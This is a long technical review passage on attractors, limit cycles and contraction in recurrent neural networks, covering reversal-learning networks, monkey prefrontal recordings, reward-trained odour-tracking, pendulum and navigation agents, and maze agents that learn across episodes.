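In Kim and colleagues' networks, a trial lasts 500 milliseconds. For the first 300 milliseconds, the network receives an input encoding its previous choice and whether that choice was rewarded. A cue to choose is also on from 250 to 300 milliseconds, and the researchers read the network's choice from its output between 350 and 400 milliseconds. Without input, a unit's activity falls to 37 percent of its starting value in 20 milliseconds. A trial lasts 25 times as long, so only the recurrent connections can carry evidence from one trial to the next.

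The networks learned by supervision rather than from reward. After a network played a block of 24 trials, a Bayesian model used all the network's choices and outcomes to estimate when the swap happened. The training target stayed with the initially better option until about four trials after the estimated swap, because monkeys also switch a few trials late, and then changed abruptly to the other option. One reviewer found it odd that the model used the whole block, since the target could then depend on outcomes the network had not yet received.

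Forty trained networks each completed 20 test blocks of 36 trials. Kim and colleagues compared them with recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, whose blocks had 80 trials. The recordings came from eight sessions, each with 573 to 1,023 neurons.

### Adding up outcomes

To find the stored evidence, the researchers regressed the activity on several task variables, including the probability of a reversal and the preferred choice. This gave one direction of the state for each variable. Let x be the position along the reversal direction at a fixed moment in trial k, such as the onset of the cue. Kim and colleagues predicted its value in the next trial with

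x(k+1) = x(k) + R(k)

where R(k) is the average shift after a reward or after a miss, whichever occurred. The predictions agreed well with both the networks and the monkeys, and about equally well at every moment of the trial. Misses raised x and rewards lowered it, as they should if x represents the probability of a swap.

The direction of these shifts is more informative than the quality of the prediction. Kim and colleagues estimated a separate pair of shifts for each trial position relative to the switch in choice. Because x rises on average until the switch and falls afterwards, the equation would reproduce that peak even if rewards and misses had the same effect. One trial also breaks the pattern, because x falls after the switch whatever the outcome. A reviewer attributed this to aligning the blocks to the trial on which behaviour changed, which nearly guarantees a peak there.

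### Still at the start, moving during the choice

In the monkeys, x was nearly constant before and while they fixed their gaze on a central point. It then rose quickly as the options appeared, fluctuated sharply and declined slowly until the reward. If x were simply a position on a line attractor, it would have stayed constant until the next outcome.

Kim and colleagues measured stability with a contraction factor, the number a that best fits

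z(t+1) = a z(t)

where z is the difference between x and its own average over a short interval. A factor below 1 means that deviations shrink. In the monkeys, the factor was below 1 well before the options appeared, close to 1 around fixation and above 1 when the options appeared.

This is only weak evidence for a point attractor at the start of each trial. The spike counts came from 300-millisecond windows that advanced by 20 milliseconds, so neighbouring values shared 93 percent of their data. Random firing around a constant rate would also give a factor somewhat below 1. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the resting states of different trials together form a line.

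The networks were at rest at the start of a trial only if they had been trained to keep their output at zero before the choice. Without that requirement, x moved more during this period. An incidental demand on the output changed the dynamics even though the networks had to store the same evidence, as with the short wait after a response in the timing tasks.

To connect the two periods, Kim and colleagues trained a regression model to predict the monkeys' x up to the reward from its values in the first 0.2 seconds of fixation. On new blocks, the mean error was 13 percent of the size of the movement. In 86 percent of trials, the model predicted x more accurately than one trained on shuffled starting values, which captured the rise and fall shared across trials but not how high each trial's path lay. The starting value therefore carries information about the whole path. But the prediction would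 also work if each trial had the same movement plus its own fixed offset, so the result alone does not show that the resting state generates the movement.

### How a moving value stays readable

A value can survive a trial even if it never stays still. Suppose that a network doubles its stored value twice on the way to a choice and then divides it by four:

| Moment | Factor since the previous moment | Weak evidence of a swap | Strong evidence of a swap |
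|---|---|---|---|
| Start of trial | | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cue | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Choice | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Start of next trial, before new feedback | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the network switches whenever the value exceeds 1 at the moment of choice, only the strong evidence makes it switch. The same variable stores the evidence and drives the decision. No step has an eigenvalue of 1, but the eigenvalues multiply to 1 over the trial, so the evidence is intact when the next outcome arrives.

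The two paths never cross, so at any given time in the trial, the larger value represents stronger evidence. But a decoder has to know the time within the trial, because the value for weak evidence reaches 0.4 at the choice, which is higher than the value for strong evidence at the start.

Kim and colleagues found this kind of separation in the recordings. After a miss, the next trial's path lay above the current one until the next outcome, and after a reward it lay below, except around the switch. Averaged over outcomes, the paths moved upward from trial to trial before the switch and downward after it. About 80 percent of the comparisons in each period had the expected sign. The order of the average paths also stayed stable within the trial.

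A reviewer objected that it was hard to imagine a system in which x did not rise before a switch and fall afterwards. Kim and colleagues answered that paths that are separate in a large population could still collide when the analysis reduces them to one dimension. They are right that the paths need not stay separate along x. In a smooth, continuous-time network without noise, two different states that receive the same inputs cannot merge in finite time, but their projections onto one direction can cross.

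Outcomes changed both where x started and how fast it rose toward the choice. It rose faster after misses and more slowly after rewards, just as the value in the small example rises faster when the evidence is stronger. In the networks, feedback pushed x up while recurrent inhibition opposed it. A miss strengthened both by about the same factor, which increased the net upward push, and a reward weakened both.

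### Why a line alone is not enough

A network can hold a memory while its activity changes if the memory and the change lie along different directions, as the remembered item and the passing time did in the vibration task. In reversal learning, the network has to keep the evidence while it chooses, so storage and transformation overlap in time. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they overlap in direction too, because the activity that accompanies the choice moves x itself. A line attractor can describe how x changes from one trial to the next, but not how it moves within a trial.

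The measured overlap in direction depends on whether the regression found the right storage direction. The regression compares trials at the same moment, so it ignores any movement that all trials share, and the direction it finds need not be perpendicular to that movement. Suppose the true storage direction is perpendicular to the shared movement, but the regression direction is tilted 20 degrees towards it. A shared movement of 3 would then change x by 3 × sin 20°, or about 1, even if the stored value stayed the same.

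A reviewer of the first version of *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* wrote that rejecting a line attractor "may be premature", because the line might be curved, with faster activity added on top. For example, if p runs from −1, a firm preference for the first option, to 1, a firm preference for the second, then x = 1 − |p| peaks in the middle of the switch, while the preference for the first option falls steadily. Both patterns appeared in the data, and one number stored along a bent line would produce both.

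In response, Kim and colleagues revised their account and now propose that states on a line attractor serve as starting points for the movement within each trial. They do not count the movement as part of the attractor, because they treat the cue and other behaviour-related inputs as external and temporary. They concede that the movement might belong to the attractor if those inputs counted as part of the system.

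After the revision, another reviewer asked whether one version of the training, either with or without the requirement to keep the output at zero, produced a cylinder instead. The state would circle around the cylinder while outcomes pushed it along the axis, so storage and behaviour would happen at the same time but use different directions.

The journal eLife still judged the evidence incomplete, citing the training of the networks and the analysis of their dynamics. The main remaining objection was that the researchers knew every weight in the networks but relied mostly on methods designed for neural recordings, where the weights are unknown. The same reviewer had warned in the first round of review that the regression might not find the direction in which a network actually computes the probability of a reversal. Kim and colleagues replied that the regression was only one way to interpret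 the data and asked the reviewers to suggest better ones. The reviewer then suggested using the Jacobians.

One could test this directly from the networks' equations by multiplying the Jacobians along a whole trial, as in Hazelden's Green's operator, with the choice and feedback held constant. If one mode of this product has an eigenvalue close to 1, the network preserves a graded value in that direction, however much the state moves during the trial. Following the same mode through the trial would show whether the choice depends on activity in that direction or unfolds in other directions.

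### Pushing the stored value

Kim and colleagues perturbed the networks by pushing the state up or down along the reversal direction, or in a random direction, for 50 milliseconds while the cue was on. A downward push on the trial when a network would have switched delayed the switch, and upward pushes on earlier trials brought it forward. Both effects grew with the strength of the push and were larger than those of random pushes.

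The experiment shows that activity in this direction influences the choice, which the regression could not establish. It is less clear whether the pushes changed the stored evidence. They came just before the choice, so they may have affected the decision directly, and the displacement of x gradually faded. Pushes one or two trials before the expected switch had weaker effects, but these too could have worked by changing a choice and so the feedback that followed. A test that separates the two explanations would keep the later choices and feedback the same and measure whether x is still displaced in the next trial.

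There was no such experiment in the monkeys, only a correlation between higher x and weaker activity for the initial choice on the trial before the switch. The stored value may also depend on other brain areas. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* reports that hippocampal activity in macaques continually tracks the probability of a reversal. Activity in the dorsomedial frontal cortex and parts of the thalamus reflects changes in the situation most clearly just before and at the choice.

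### One update per trial

A much smaller network is enough to describe how choices change from trial to trial. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fits networks with only a few units to the choices of individual animals and people, including two monkeys from the same reversal experiment. Each network updates its state once per trial, using the last choice and its outcome, and then predicts the probability of each option. For the monkeys, networks with two units predicted choices best.

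In a standard learning model with one value for each option, repeated rewards for the first option move its value to a fixed level and leave the other value unchanged. The fixed points for this input therefore form a line, and the position along it stores the value of the unchosen option. A two-unit network fitted to one monkey's choices had a similar structure, but after an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option drifted towards that of the other option instead of towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to the standard model, the model predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

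In a one-unit network fitted to the same monkey, repeated misses moved the preference towards indifference. In a Bayesian model, a miss on one option acts like a reward for the other, so repeated misses lead to a firm preference for the other option. Kim and colleagues trained their networks to imitate a Bayesian model, so those networks may store evidence differently from the monkeys, even if they switch at similar times.

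In *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to 641 people who chose between two slot machines with varying payouts. They first trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a two-unit network for each person to imitate the large network's predictions for that person. To find fixed points, they held the choice and the payout constant. Each person's network had two lines of fixed points, one for each machine.

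The angle between the lines shows how an outcome for one machine affects the value of the other. At 90 degrees the two values change independently, and at 180 degrees a gain for one is an equal loss for the other. People's networks varied between these patterns. They also differed in how large a payout had to be to favour choosing the same machine again.

Each point on these lines belongs to a different payout, whereas the line attractor in the evidence task let the state rest at many points under the same input. Xiong and colleagues call the points marginally stable, but each line shows only where a preference would settle if the same payout kept coming. It does not show that the network could hold any value along the line under a constant payout.

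Neither set of fitted networks could have revealed movement like that in the prefrontal recordings, because each trial is a single step, with no states between the old preference and the new one. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier networks seemed to follow a line attractor in related tasks because those networks' trials had only one or a few steps, which left little room for other dynamics.

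## Agents trained by reward on decisions and odour tracking

In the reversal task, a network's choice affected only the feedback it received at the start of the next trial. A recurrent policy is a recurrent network that chooses an agent's actions from the agent's observations and the network's state, and these actions affect its input at every step. The agent observes different things depending on whether it turns left or right, so it is unclear which input to hold constant when searching for fixed points. A search with a constant observation describes an agent that keeps acting while nothing around it changes, which may never happen.

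Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, study a network that pushes a mass toward position 0 but senses only the mass's position. At each step, the position changes by the velocity, and the velocity changes by the push. Suppose that the network has no recurrent connections and that its push is σ times the position. All its own eigenvalues are 0, because it forgets each position at once. But the network and the mass together have the eigenvalues

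1 ± √σ

With σ = −0.04, these are 1 ± 0.2i, which have a magnitude of 1.02. The mass swings back and forth about once every 32 steps, and each swing is wider than the last.

Adding one unit that holds the previous position is enough to stop this. If the push is −0.04 times the position minus 0.3 times the change in position since the last step, the largest eigenvalue of the combined system has a magnitude of 0.71, and the mass comes to rest at 0. The network's own eigenvalues are still all 0, because the new unit only delays its input by one step. Ger and Barak's trained networks went through similar stages. They first pushed against the position, which made the mass oscillate, and later learned to estimate its velocity.

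One way to avoid choosing a frozen input is to treat the agent and its environment as a single system, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. Another is to estimate the effect of the input from recorded activity. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) does this for agents in three environments by fitting

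next state ≈ A × state + B × input

where the input combines the observation, the previous action and the previous reward. A describes the network's own dynamics, and B describes how the input changes the state.

In an agent, though, A and B are hard to separate because the input depends partly on the state. If the state is a single number and the input always equals it, then A = 0.5 with B = 0.4 gives the same predictions as A = 0.9 with B = 0. We can distinguish these two networks only by using input that the state does not determine, such as chance events in the environment.

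### One decision task, two kinds of training

Training by reward does not by itself create this problem. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* (Song, Yang and Wang, 2017) distinguishes supervised learning, which gives a network the correct response as a target, from reinforcement learning, which gives feedback only on the network's actions. If those actions don't affect the next stimulus, an analyst can still hold the stimulus constant.

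Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, compared the two kinds of training on a version of the monkeys' decision task. They trained 250-unit networks either by supervision or with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and stopped training each network once it reached 95 percent accuracy. Each trial had a fixation stage, a stimulus stage, a delay and a decision. The network had to compare two noisy signals while they were on, ignore another pair, and keep its choice, a single bit, through the delay.

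Kononov and colleagues found the attractors by lengthening the stimulus stage until the activity reached a lasting pattern. This was sometimes a fixed point and sometimes a quasi-periodic attractor, a closed curve that the state keeps travelling round without ever exactly repeating.

The second type arises because the units in these networks are linear above zero and silent below it. Suppose two units have a fixed point at an activity of 1 each, and activity spirals away from it with eigenvalues of magnitude 1.1. A displacement of 0.1 grows to about 1 in 24 steps. One unit's activity then reaches zero and cannot fall further, which can stop the spiral from growing forever and leave a lasting oscillation around the unstable fixed point.

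Networks trained by reward had many more quasi-periodic attractors during the stimulus than networks trained by supervision, which nearly always had fixed points. These oscillations were most common when the evidence was weak. The difference also appeared in a simpler version of the task without a context cue. The reward-trained network that Kononov and colleagues describe in detail had two stable fixed points for the choice itself.

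The choice does not always rest at a fixed point, however. Kononov, Maslennikov and Nekorkin (2025), in *Dynamics of recurrent neural networks with piecewise linear activation function*, trained 89 networks by reward and show one in which a quasi-periodic attractor holds one of the two answers through the delay. They also built a two-unit network for the version without context. From its published weights, one can calculate the attractors at each stage:

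| Stage | Attractors, as the activities of the two units |
|---|---|
| Only the first stimulus on | (0, 0) |
| Only the second stimulus on | (1.74, 0) |
| Delay | (0, 2.86) and (3.83, 0), separated by a saddle at (2, 1) |

While a stimulus is on, there is only one attractor, and the state moves there whichever answer it held before. This erases the old answer and puts the state on one side of the border between the basins of the two delay attractors. When the stimulus ends, the state moves to (0, 2.86) if the first stimulus was on and to (3.83, 0) if the second was. Only these delay attractors store the answer, as the attractors during the stimulus are part of the transformation that sets it.

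If a constant stimulus has a single attractor, a state that has settled there depends only on that stimulus and holds no information about how the evidence arrived. To keep a running total, a network would need many resting positions under the same input, as on a line attractor, or would have to answer before its state settled. This is a reason to doubt Kononov and colleagues' suggestion that the quasi-periodic attractors let a network integrate evidence flexibly.

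Because the stimuli were prolonged, it is also unclear how much the two types of attractor differ within a normal trial. Over 20 steps, a rotating mode with an eigenvalue of magnitude 1.01 grows by 22 percent, and one with magnitude 0.99 shrinks by 18 percent. The first leads to an oscillation and the second to a fixed point, but a short stimulus might end before the difference matters.

### Where the oscillations might come from

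Kononov and colleagues drew the initial weights at random between −δ and δ. Wider ranges made quasi-periodic attractors much more common after training by reward but hardly changed the result of supervised training. They conclude that reward-driven exploration uses the varied dynamics present at the start, while supervised training removes them.

A simpler possibility is that reward training leaves more of the starting network intact. For a random matrix of this kind with 250 units, the largest eigenvalue has a magnitude of about 9.1δ, so it exceeds 1 once δ is above 0.11. Silent units raise this threshold for δ somewhat. A network with widely spread initial weights may therefore oscillate before training. If reward training changes such a network only as much as the task requires, the oscillations could remain even though they don't help with the task.

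Kononov and colleagues consider the oscillations useful, partly because the oscillations became more common as performance improved, but they leave testing for a causal role to future work. Researchers could do this by suppressing the rotating modes in a trained network and measuring its accuracy on weak evidence.

Ger and Barak's comparison shows a different effect, because in their task the network's actions change its input. One network learned by controlling a mass. An identical network learned to imitate an already trained controller's responses to random inputs. Partway through training, the imitator became much worse at controlling the mass, although this was barely visible in its imitation error. Its training did not penalize the later consequences of a push. Both networks ended with similar control, so the kind of training affected the course of learning more than the final performance.

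### Tracking an odour that comes and goes

An insect following an odour upwind encounters it in patches, because turbulent air breaks up the plume. Between patches it has to act on what it remembers. In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) trained agents with 64-unit recurrent networks on a simulation of this problem. At each step, an agent sensed the local odour concentration and the wind relative to its own heading, then chose how far to turn and how fast to move. An episode lasted up to 300 steps, or 12 seconds.

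Singh and colleagues trained 14 such agents with PPO and analysed the five that performed best. They found no fixed points, even though five to eight directions of the state accounted for 90 percent of the variation in each agent's activity.

However, at least one fixed point must exist for every frozen input. Each unit's activity lies between −1 and 1, and with the input frozen, the update maps this bounded set of states continuously into itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies. The search must therefore have missed these points, perhaps because they are unstable or far from the states that the agents visit. In either case, the agents are unlikely to store their memories there.

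Singh and colleagues describe two broad patterns in how the network's state moves, rather than fixed points. When an agent had lost the plume for more than about a second, it flew in spirals or from side to side, and its network's state moved round an approximate loop. When it was tracking the plume, the state followed a funnel-like path. The two patterns overlapped, and the states of agents that had only just lost the odour lay in a less orderly region between them. Four of the five agents showed this arrangement.

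The loop resembles a limit cycle, but the network may not produce it alone. A lost agent smells nothing, but its wind input rotates as it spirals, which could drive the network's state round a loop even if the network would come to rest without that rotation. Replaying the flight with the wind input held constant would show whether the loop continues.

### What the odour trackers remembered

Despite the missing fixed points, the state contained several quantities that the agents could not sense directly. These included the time since the last contact with odour and a running average of odour concentration, best matched by a window of about 7 steps. The state also represented the agent's heading relative to the ground and, less accurately, how often it had met odour over about the last 47 steps.

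Singh and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which of six kinds of action an agent would take next. Given only the current wind and odour, it was right 49 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the agent. When they added the four remembered quantities, accuracy rose to between 67 and 84 percent. Time since the last odour contact was always one of the two most useful predictors, along with one component of the wind.

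A decaying signal is enough to store the time since an agent last encountered an odour. Suppose each contact sets a number to 1, which then falls by 8 percent per step. The number is 0.37 after 12 steps and 0.12 after 25. The agent could start searching when it drops below 0.12. The only fixed point is at 0, which the number approaches as the agent's memory of the contact disappears.

The agents' flight paths also suggest that they use memory. When the wind changed direction, the agents tended to fly along the local centreline of the plume, which was still at an angle to the new wind. An agent senses odour only at its own position, so it has to combine information from several odour contacts to follow the plume's shape.

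Prediction does not prove that the network uses the stored time. One could test this while the agent is still in the plume by moving the network's state toward where it would be a second after the agent lost the odour. If the agent then begins to search too early, the stored time affects its actions.

### Short time constants and a longer memory

Singh and colleagues measured how long the networks retained information by computing the Jacobian at each state along six flights, with the input set to zero. Most modes had time constants under about 12 steps, or half a second. Each agent's longest time constant, averaged over the flights, was between 57 and 117 steps, but its fifth longest was only 6 to 10. A few modes could therefore carry information, such as the rate of odour contacts, for seconds.

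These numbers are less informative than the time constants at a fixed point. The input was not zero during the flights, and a different input gives a different Jacobian. The calculation also leaves out growing modes. Even with the right input, the eigenvalues at individual steps may not show how long a disturbance lasts on a moving path. Suppose that the Jacobian alternates between

A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]

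If the Jacobians A and B alternate, a number that starts in the second coordinate survives indefinitely, because A moves it into the first coordinate and B moves it back. Each matrix has only eigenvalues of 0, which on its own suggests no lasting memory. Multiplying the Jacobians along the flight, as in Hazelden's analysis of multitask networks, would reveal the memory.

Singh and colleagues examined memory without using eigenvalues, by comparing the recurrent agents with memoryless feedforward networks that received the last 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 steps of observations as input. A longer history made no significant difference in steady wind, but when the wind changed direction, networks with more history found the source more often. The recurrent agents generally outperformed the feedforward networks, most of all in changing wind.

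The trend among the feedforward networks is good evidence that changing wind makes memory useful. The gap between them and the recurrent agents is harder to interpret, because the recurrent agents trained for 5 million steps and the feedforward networks for only 2 million. The longest history given to the feedforward networks also covered just under half a second, so the comparison can't show how much a memory of one or two seconds would have helped.

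### A goal where the agent can rest

Reward-trained controllers can have clear fixed points when their task includes a place to stop. Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024), in *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, trained 64-unit networks to balance a pendulum upright. In networks that sensed only the pendulum's angle, the network states formed a ring that represented the angle. During training, a stable fixed point appeared for the upright position, and later an unstable one appeared for the hanging position. The controller earned more reward as the stable point moved closer to its final location.

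A real pendulum, by contrast, is stable when it hangs and unstable when it is upright. An upright pendulum needs no push, so the observation, the action and the state can all stay constant. An odour tracker has no such resting place before it reaches the source, and then the episode ends. This difference may explain why fixed points are easy to find in the pendulum task but not in odour tracking.

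The pendulum's fixed point still doesn't need to store anything, because the angle is always in the input. The network has to store the recent change in angle, from which it can compute the velocity.

### Maps and landmarks in navigation agents

Rest is similarly hard to define for a navigation agent, because it moves at every step. Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, studied agents that had to find a reward in a square arena while seeing only the eight squares around them. Each agent had a 512-unit network that also received the agent's last action as input. No action meant "stand still", so Xu and Barak represented rest by setting this input to the average of the four possible moves.

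The averaged action only approximates standing still. For example, if one move gives a unit an input of 2 and the other three give 0, the average of the four tanh responses is 0.24, but the response to the average input is 0.46. Xu and Barak therefore checked how long the approximation remained useful by recording states from a moving agent, letting each one evolve under the averaged action, and testing whether the resulting states still helped to decode position. Accuracy began to fall after about 25 steps as the states moved toward irrelevant fixed points, so running the network until its state stopped changing would have lost the structure they were looking for.

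They prepared the networks in different ways before any training by reward. While an outside program moved the agent at random, some networks learned to represent its position and others learned to represent the last wall it had touched. Further networks kept their random weights. Training by reward then changed only the output weights. Of the three networks that Xu and Barak analysed most closely, the one prepared on position did best with a new barrier, and the one prepared on the last wall did best in enlarged arenas:

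| Preparation | Structure found | Score with a new barrier | Score in enlarged arenas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Approximately four planes of slow points, one for each last wall | 0.73 | −0.36 |
| Last wall | Four separate points | −0.94 | 0.48 |
| None | No slow points | −0.15 | 0.26 |

An agent that failed every trial would score −1. The network with a map of positions could find a way round a new barrier, but its map did not fit a larger arena. The network that remembered walls could follow a rule such as turning at a certain wall, which still works when the walls are further apart.

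The attractors match the information each network had to keep. Position takes two continuous numbers, which a plane can store, and the last wall is one of four possibilities, which four points can store. The unprepared network could still solve some tasks with a transient memory of the last wall, so slow points helped with particular tasks but were not necessary for navigation in general.

However, these attractors came from the preparation, not from reward. Networks that Xu and Barak trained by reward from the start, including the recurrent weights, learned the basic task and did fairly well with barriers, but failed in enlarged arenas.

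## Agents that learn mazes and video games across episodes

The odour trackers needed their memory for seconds at a time. An agent that attempts the same maze several times can use what it learned on the first attempt if its network's state carries over to the next. Li and colleagues trained agents this way and found that, once an agent knew its way through the maze, its network's state followed a closed loop, much like the limit cycles in the delay tasks.

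### Learning a maze without changing a weight

Each maze is a 10-by-10 grid in which every square has a 30 percent chance of being blocked. Li and colleagues discarded mazes that had no solution. The agent sees only the 3-by-3 block of squares around it and can move up, down, left or right. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start of the same maze and tries again, without its network's state being reset. The weights do not change during these attempts, so the state has to store whatever the agent has learned about the maze.

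Li and colleagues trained GRU (gated recurrent network) agents on mazes using evolution strategies. This method tries many random changes to the weights and shifts the weights toward the changes that scored best, without computing a gradient. The score depended on the length of the last path to the goal, so exploring early did not lower it. Other agents played Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. These agents saw 64 by 64 pixel colour images, were trained mostly with PPO, and kept their state across two to five episodes on the same level. The study used plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, a newer recurrent design from the family of state space models.

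*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) reports that agents in a similar maze task took long, winding routes at first and much shorter ones later in the same maze. Random networks and networks without gates rarely improved in this way.

To repeat a good route, an agent needs to know the route and how far along it has gone, but it does not need a complete map. It has to keep track of its place because two squares can look identical through a 3-by-3 window and require different moves. The route stays the same from one episode to the next, but the agent's place on it changes at every step, and the network has to use both to work out the next move.

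### A fixed point for a whole episode

Fixed points found by holding the observation constant reveal little about an agent that sees something new at almost every step. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) set the sensory input to zero to find fixed points in a network that controls a simulated four-legged robot. Their most robust network had two attractors with a saddle between them. While the robot walked, the network's state moved in a loop around all three points without reaching them.

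Li and colleagues instead treat the agent and its environment as one system. Its state is the pair (s, h), where s describes the environment, including the agent's position, and h is the network's state. During an episode, s and h each update based on the other at every step. When the episode ends, s resets to the start and h stays the same.

This pair never stops changing while the agent moves, but it can repeat. Suppose that the agent follows the same route in every episode and that the route takes T steps. Let F₁ be the network's update with the first observation, F₂ the update with the second, and so on. The change in h over a whole episode is then

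S(h) = F_T(… F₂(F₁(h)) …)

A state h\* with S(h\*) = h\* is a fixed point of the whole-episode map. The network passes through T different states during the episode and returns to h\* by the start of the next one. Li and colleagues call S a stroboscopic map because it gives the state only once per episode, as a strobe light shows a spinning wheel only at each flash.

The single unit from the three-bit section, with update tanh(2h + u), can illustrate this. Let its input alternate between +0.3 and −0.3, so that an "episode" lasts two steps. Where the unit ends up depends on where it starts:

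| Input | State on the upper cycle | State on the lower cycle |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0.97 | −0.93 |
| −0.3 | 0.93 | −0.97 |

Both cycles repeat for as long as the input does. The map S has stable fixed points at 0.93 and −0.97 and an unstable one at about −0.10. Its slope at the two stable points is about 0.03, so a small disturbance shrinks by 97 percent in each episode. The input is the same in both columns, and the unit stores one bit by which cycle it is on.

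An agent also produces its own input through its actions. Suppose the unit controls an agent that moves right when h is above 0.95 and left otherwise, and the agent sees −0.3 after moving right and +0.3 after moving left. On the upper cycle, the agent moves right at 0.97 and left at 0.93, so its input alternates between −0.3 and +0.3, which keeps the cycle going. On the lower cycle, it always moves left, so it sees +0.3 at every step, and the state leaves the cycle and settles near −0.91. The lower cycle therefore lasts only if the alternating input comes from a source other than the agent's own actions.

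Li and colleagues prove that a repeating input must produce a cycle under certain conditions. Suppose the network never leaves some region of states, and each step there multiplies the distance between any two states by at most λ, where λ is less than 1. Over T steps, the distance is then multiplied by at most λᵀ, which is 0.12 for λ = 0.9 and T = 20. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, S has exactly one fixed point in that region, and every state there approaches its cycle. Other regions can still have their own cycles, as in the one-unit example.

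### Do disturbed states return?

To measure this shrinkage, or contraction, Li and colleagues ran the agent and its environment twice from almost the same state and tracked the distance between the two runs for 1,000 steps. They then averaged the logarithm of the factor by which the distance changed at each step. An average of −0.01 means that the distance shrinks to about 0.005 percent of its original size over 1,000 steps. The values were positive for untrained networks but clustered below zero for trained agents in all three settings they plot (a GRU in mazes, and a GRU and a Mamba network in the game Jumper).

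A very small disturbance may not change the agent's moves in a maze, in which case its observations also stay the same. The test then measures only how the network responds to a fixed sequence of inputs. Li and colleagues therefore also added random noise to the network's state on many mazes and game levels. In most cases the state briefly left its loop and then returned to it.

In the walking robot, states likewise returned to the loop in less than half a stride, but a push along the loop shifted the timing of the gait, as it would on a free-running limit cycle. In a maze, the agent's position ties the timing to the route, so the effect of even a push along the loop can disappear.

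Bossfight and Bigfish were exceptions. After a disturbance, the state took much longer to come near a stable loop, and on some levels it only partly settled. In both games, the player mainly has to react to the current positions of enemies, projectiles or fish that move on their own. The observations therefore do not repeat closely from one episode to the next, so there is no single S whose fixed point one could look for.

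### A hundred thousand starting states

The resets alone might explain the loops. If the agent returns to the start every 20 steps, its observations repeat every 20 steps, and a network that merely follows its input will repeat as well. To test this, Li and colleagues recorded the observations from one episode of a trained agent and played them repeatedly, typically for 1,000 steps, to 100,000 copies of its network that started from random states.

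They then applied two filters. The first kept only states that returned to the same place after one more episode. For the cycles that passed, the distance between the state at the start and end of an episode (the closure error) was about 0.00001. The second filter kept only cycles whose most likely action at every step was the one the agent had actually taken. In an environment without randomness, such a cycle sustains itself because its actions lead to the same observations that drive it. Most of the stable cycles failed the second filter, as the lower cycle does in the one-unit example. The ones that passed formed a few separate clusters, and untrained networks had none.

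*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that data for testing a recurrent agent must come from coherent trajectories that the agent could experience. Random starting states do not meet this condition. The action filter also solves this problem, because a cycle that reproduces its own actions is such a trajectory.

The closure error is small partly because the first filter had already removed cycles that did not close. An error of 0.00001 also does not show whether a cycle is perfect or drifts by that much per episode, just as a small q does not show whether a point is fixed or slow. This difference is unimportant for an agent that plays a level a few times.

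The failed cycles may be the most useful result for understanding storage. *RNNs of RNNs* (Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine, 2021) describes a contracting system as one that forgets its starting state exponentially fast. If the policy contracted everywhere, all 100,000 copies would have ended on the same cycle, and their state would soon have depended only on recent observations. The agent could then have kept to its route only because it kept seeing the same walls as it walked. But the copies ended on many different cycles under identical observations, so the network can hold information that its current input does not supply. Contraction erases differences between states in the same cycle's basin, leaving the difference between cycles intact.

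### Zero eigenvalues and a growing disturbance

Li and colleagues offer one more, weaker piece of evidence for contraction. They computed the Jacobian at 50 successive states from the loop of a maze agent and found that every eigenvalue had a negative real part. They conclude that the whole loop lies in a contracting region.

The calculation leaves out the observations, although they change the network's response at every step. It also subtracts the present state from the next one and treats the difference as a rate of change in continuous time. An eigenvalue of −2 in the original discrete-time network then becomes −3 and counts as stable, even though the disturbance doubles in size at each step.

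The third difficulty would remain if the observations and the step size were right. Kozachkov and colleagues point out that several machine learning papers treat negative eigenvalues at every moment as proof of stability, and that this is false in general when the Jacobian changes. In the section on odour tracking, two alternating matrices preserved a disturbance although all their eigenvalues were 0. *Polynomial Norms* (2017) contains a version with entries of 2 instead of 1, which makes the disturbance grow:

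A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

Repeating either matrix destroys any disturbance within two steps. If they alternate, a disturbance that starts as (0, 1) doubles at each step:

| Step | Matrix applied | Its eigenvalues | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | (0, 1) |
| 1 | A | 0 and 0 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | B | 0 and 0 | (0, 4) |
| 3 | A | 0 and 0 | (8, 0) |
| 4 | B | 0 and 0 | (0, 16) |

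Over two steps the combined matrix is

BA = [[0, 0], [0, 4]]

which has an eigenvalue of 4. After 50 steps the disturbance would be about 10¹⁵ times its original size. Yet in Li and colleagues' convention every eigenvalue would be −1 at all 50 steps, and the loop would pass their test.

A stricter condition, that no Jacobian along the path stretches any direction, would rule this out, because a product of such Jacobians can't stretch any direction either. Each of the two matrices stretches one direction by a factor of 2, so both would fail. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a trained network could violate it at some steps and still contract over an episode. For small disturbances, the eigenvalues of the whole-episode map, computed from the product of the Jacobians with the real observations, would determine whether it does.

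The paired runs come close to doing this because they include the observations and track the accumulated effect of all the steps, whatever the eigenvalues at each one. For the two matrices, the average logarithm would be 0.69, clearly positive. The recoveries after random noise and the convergence from random starting states support the same conclusion for larger disturbances. The case for attracting cycles would therefore be just as strong without the eigenvalue test.

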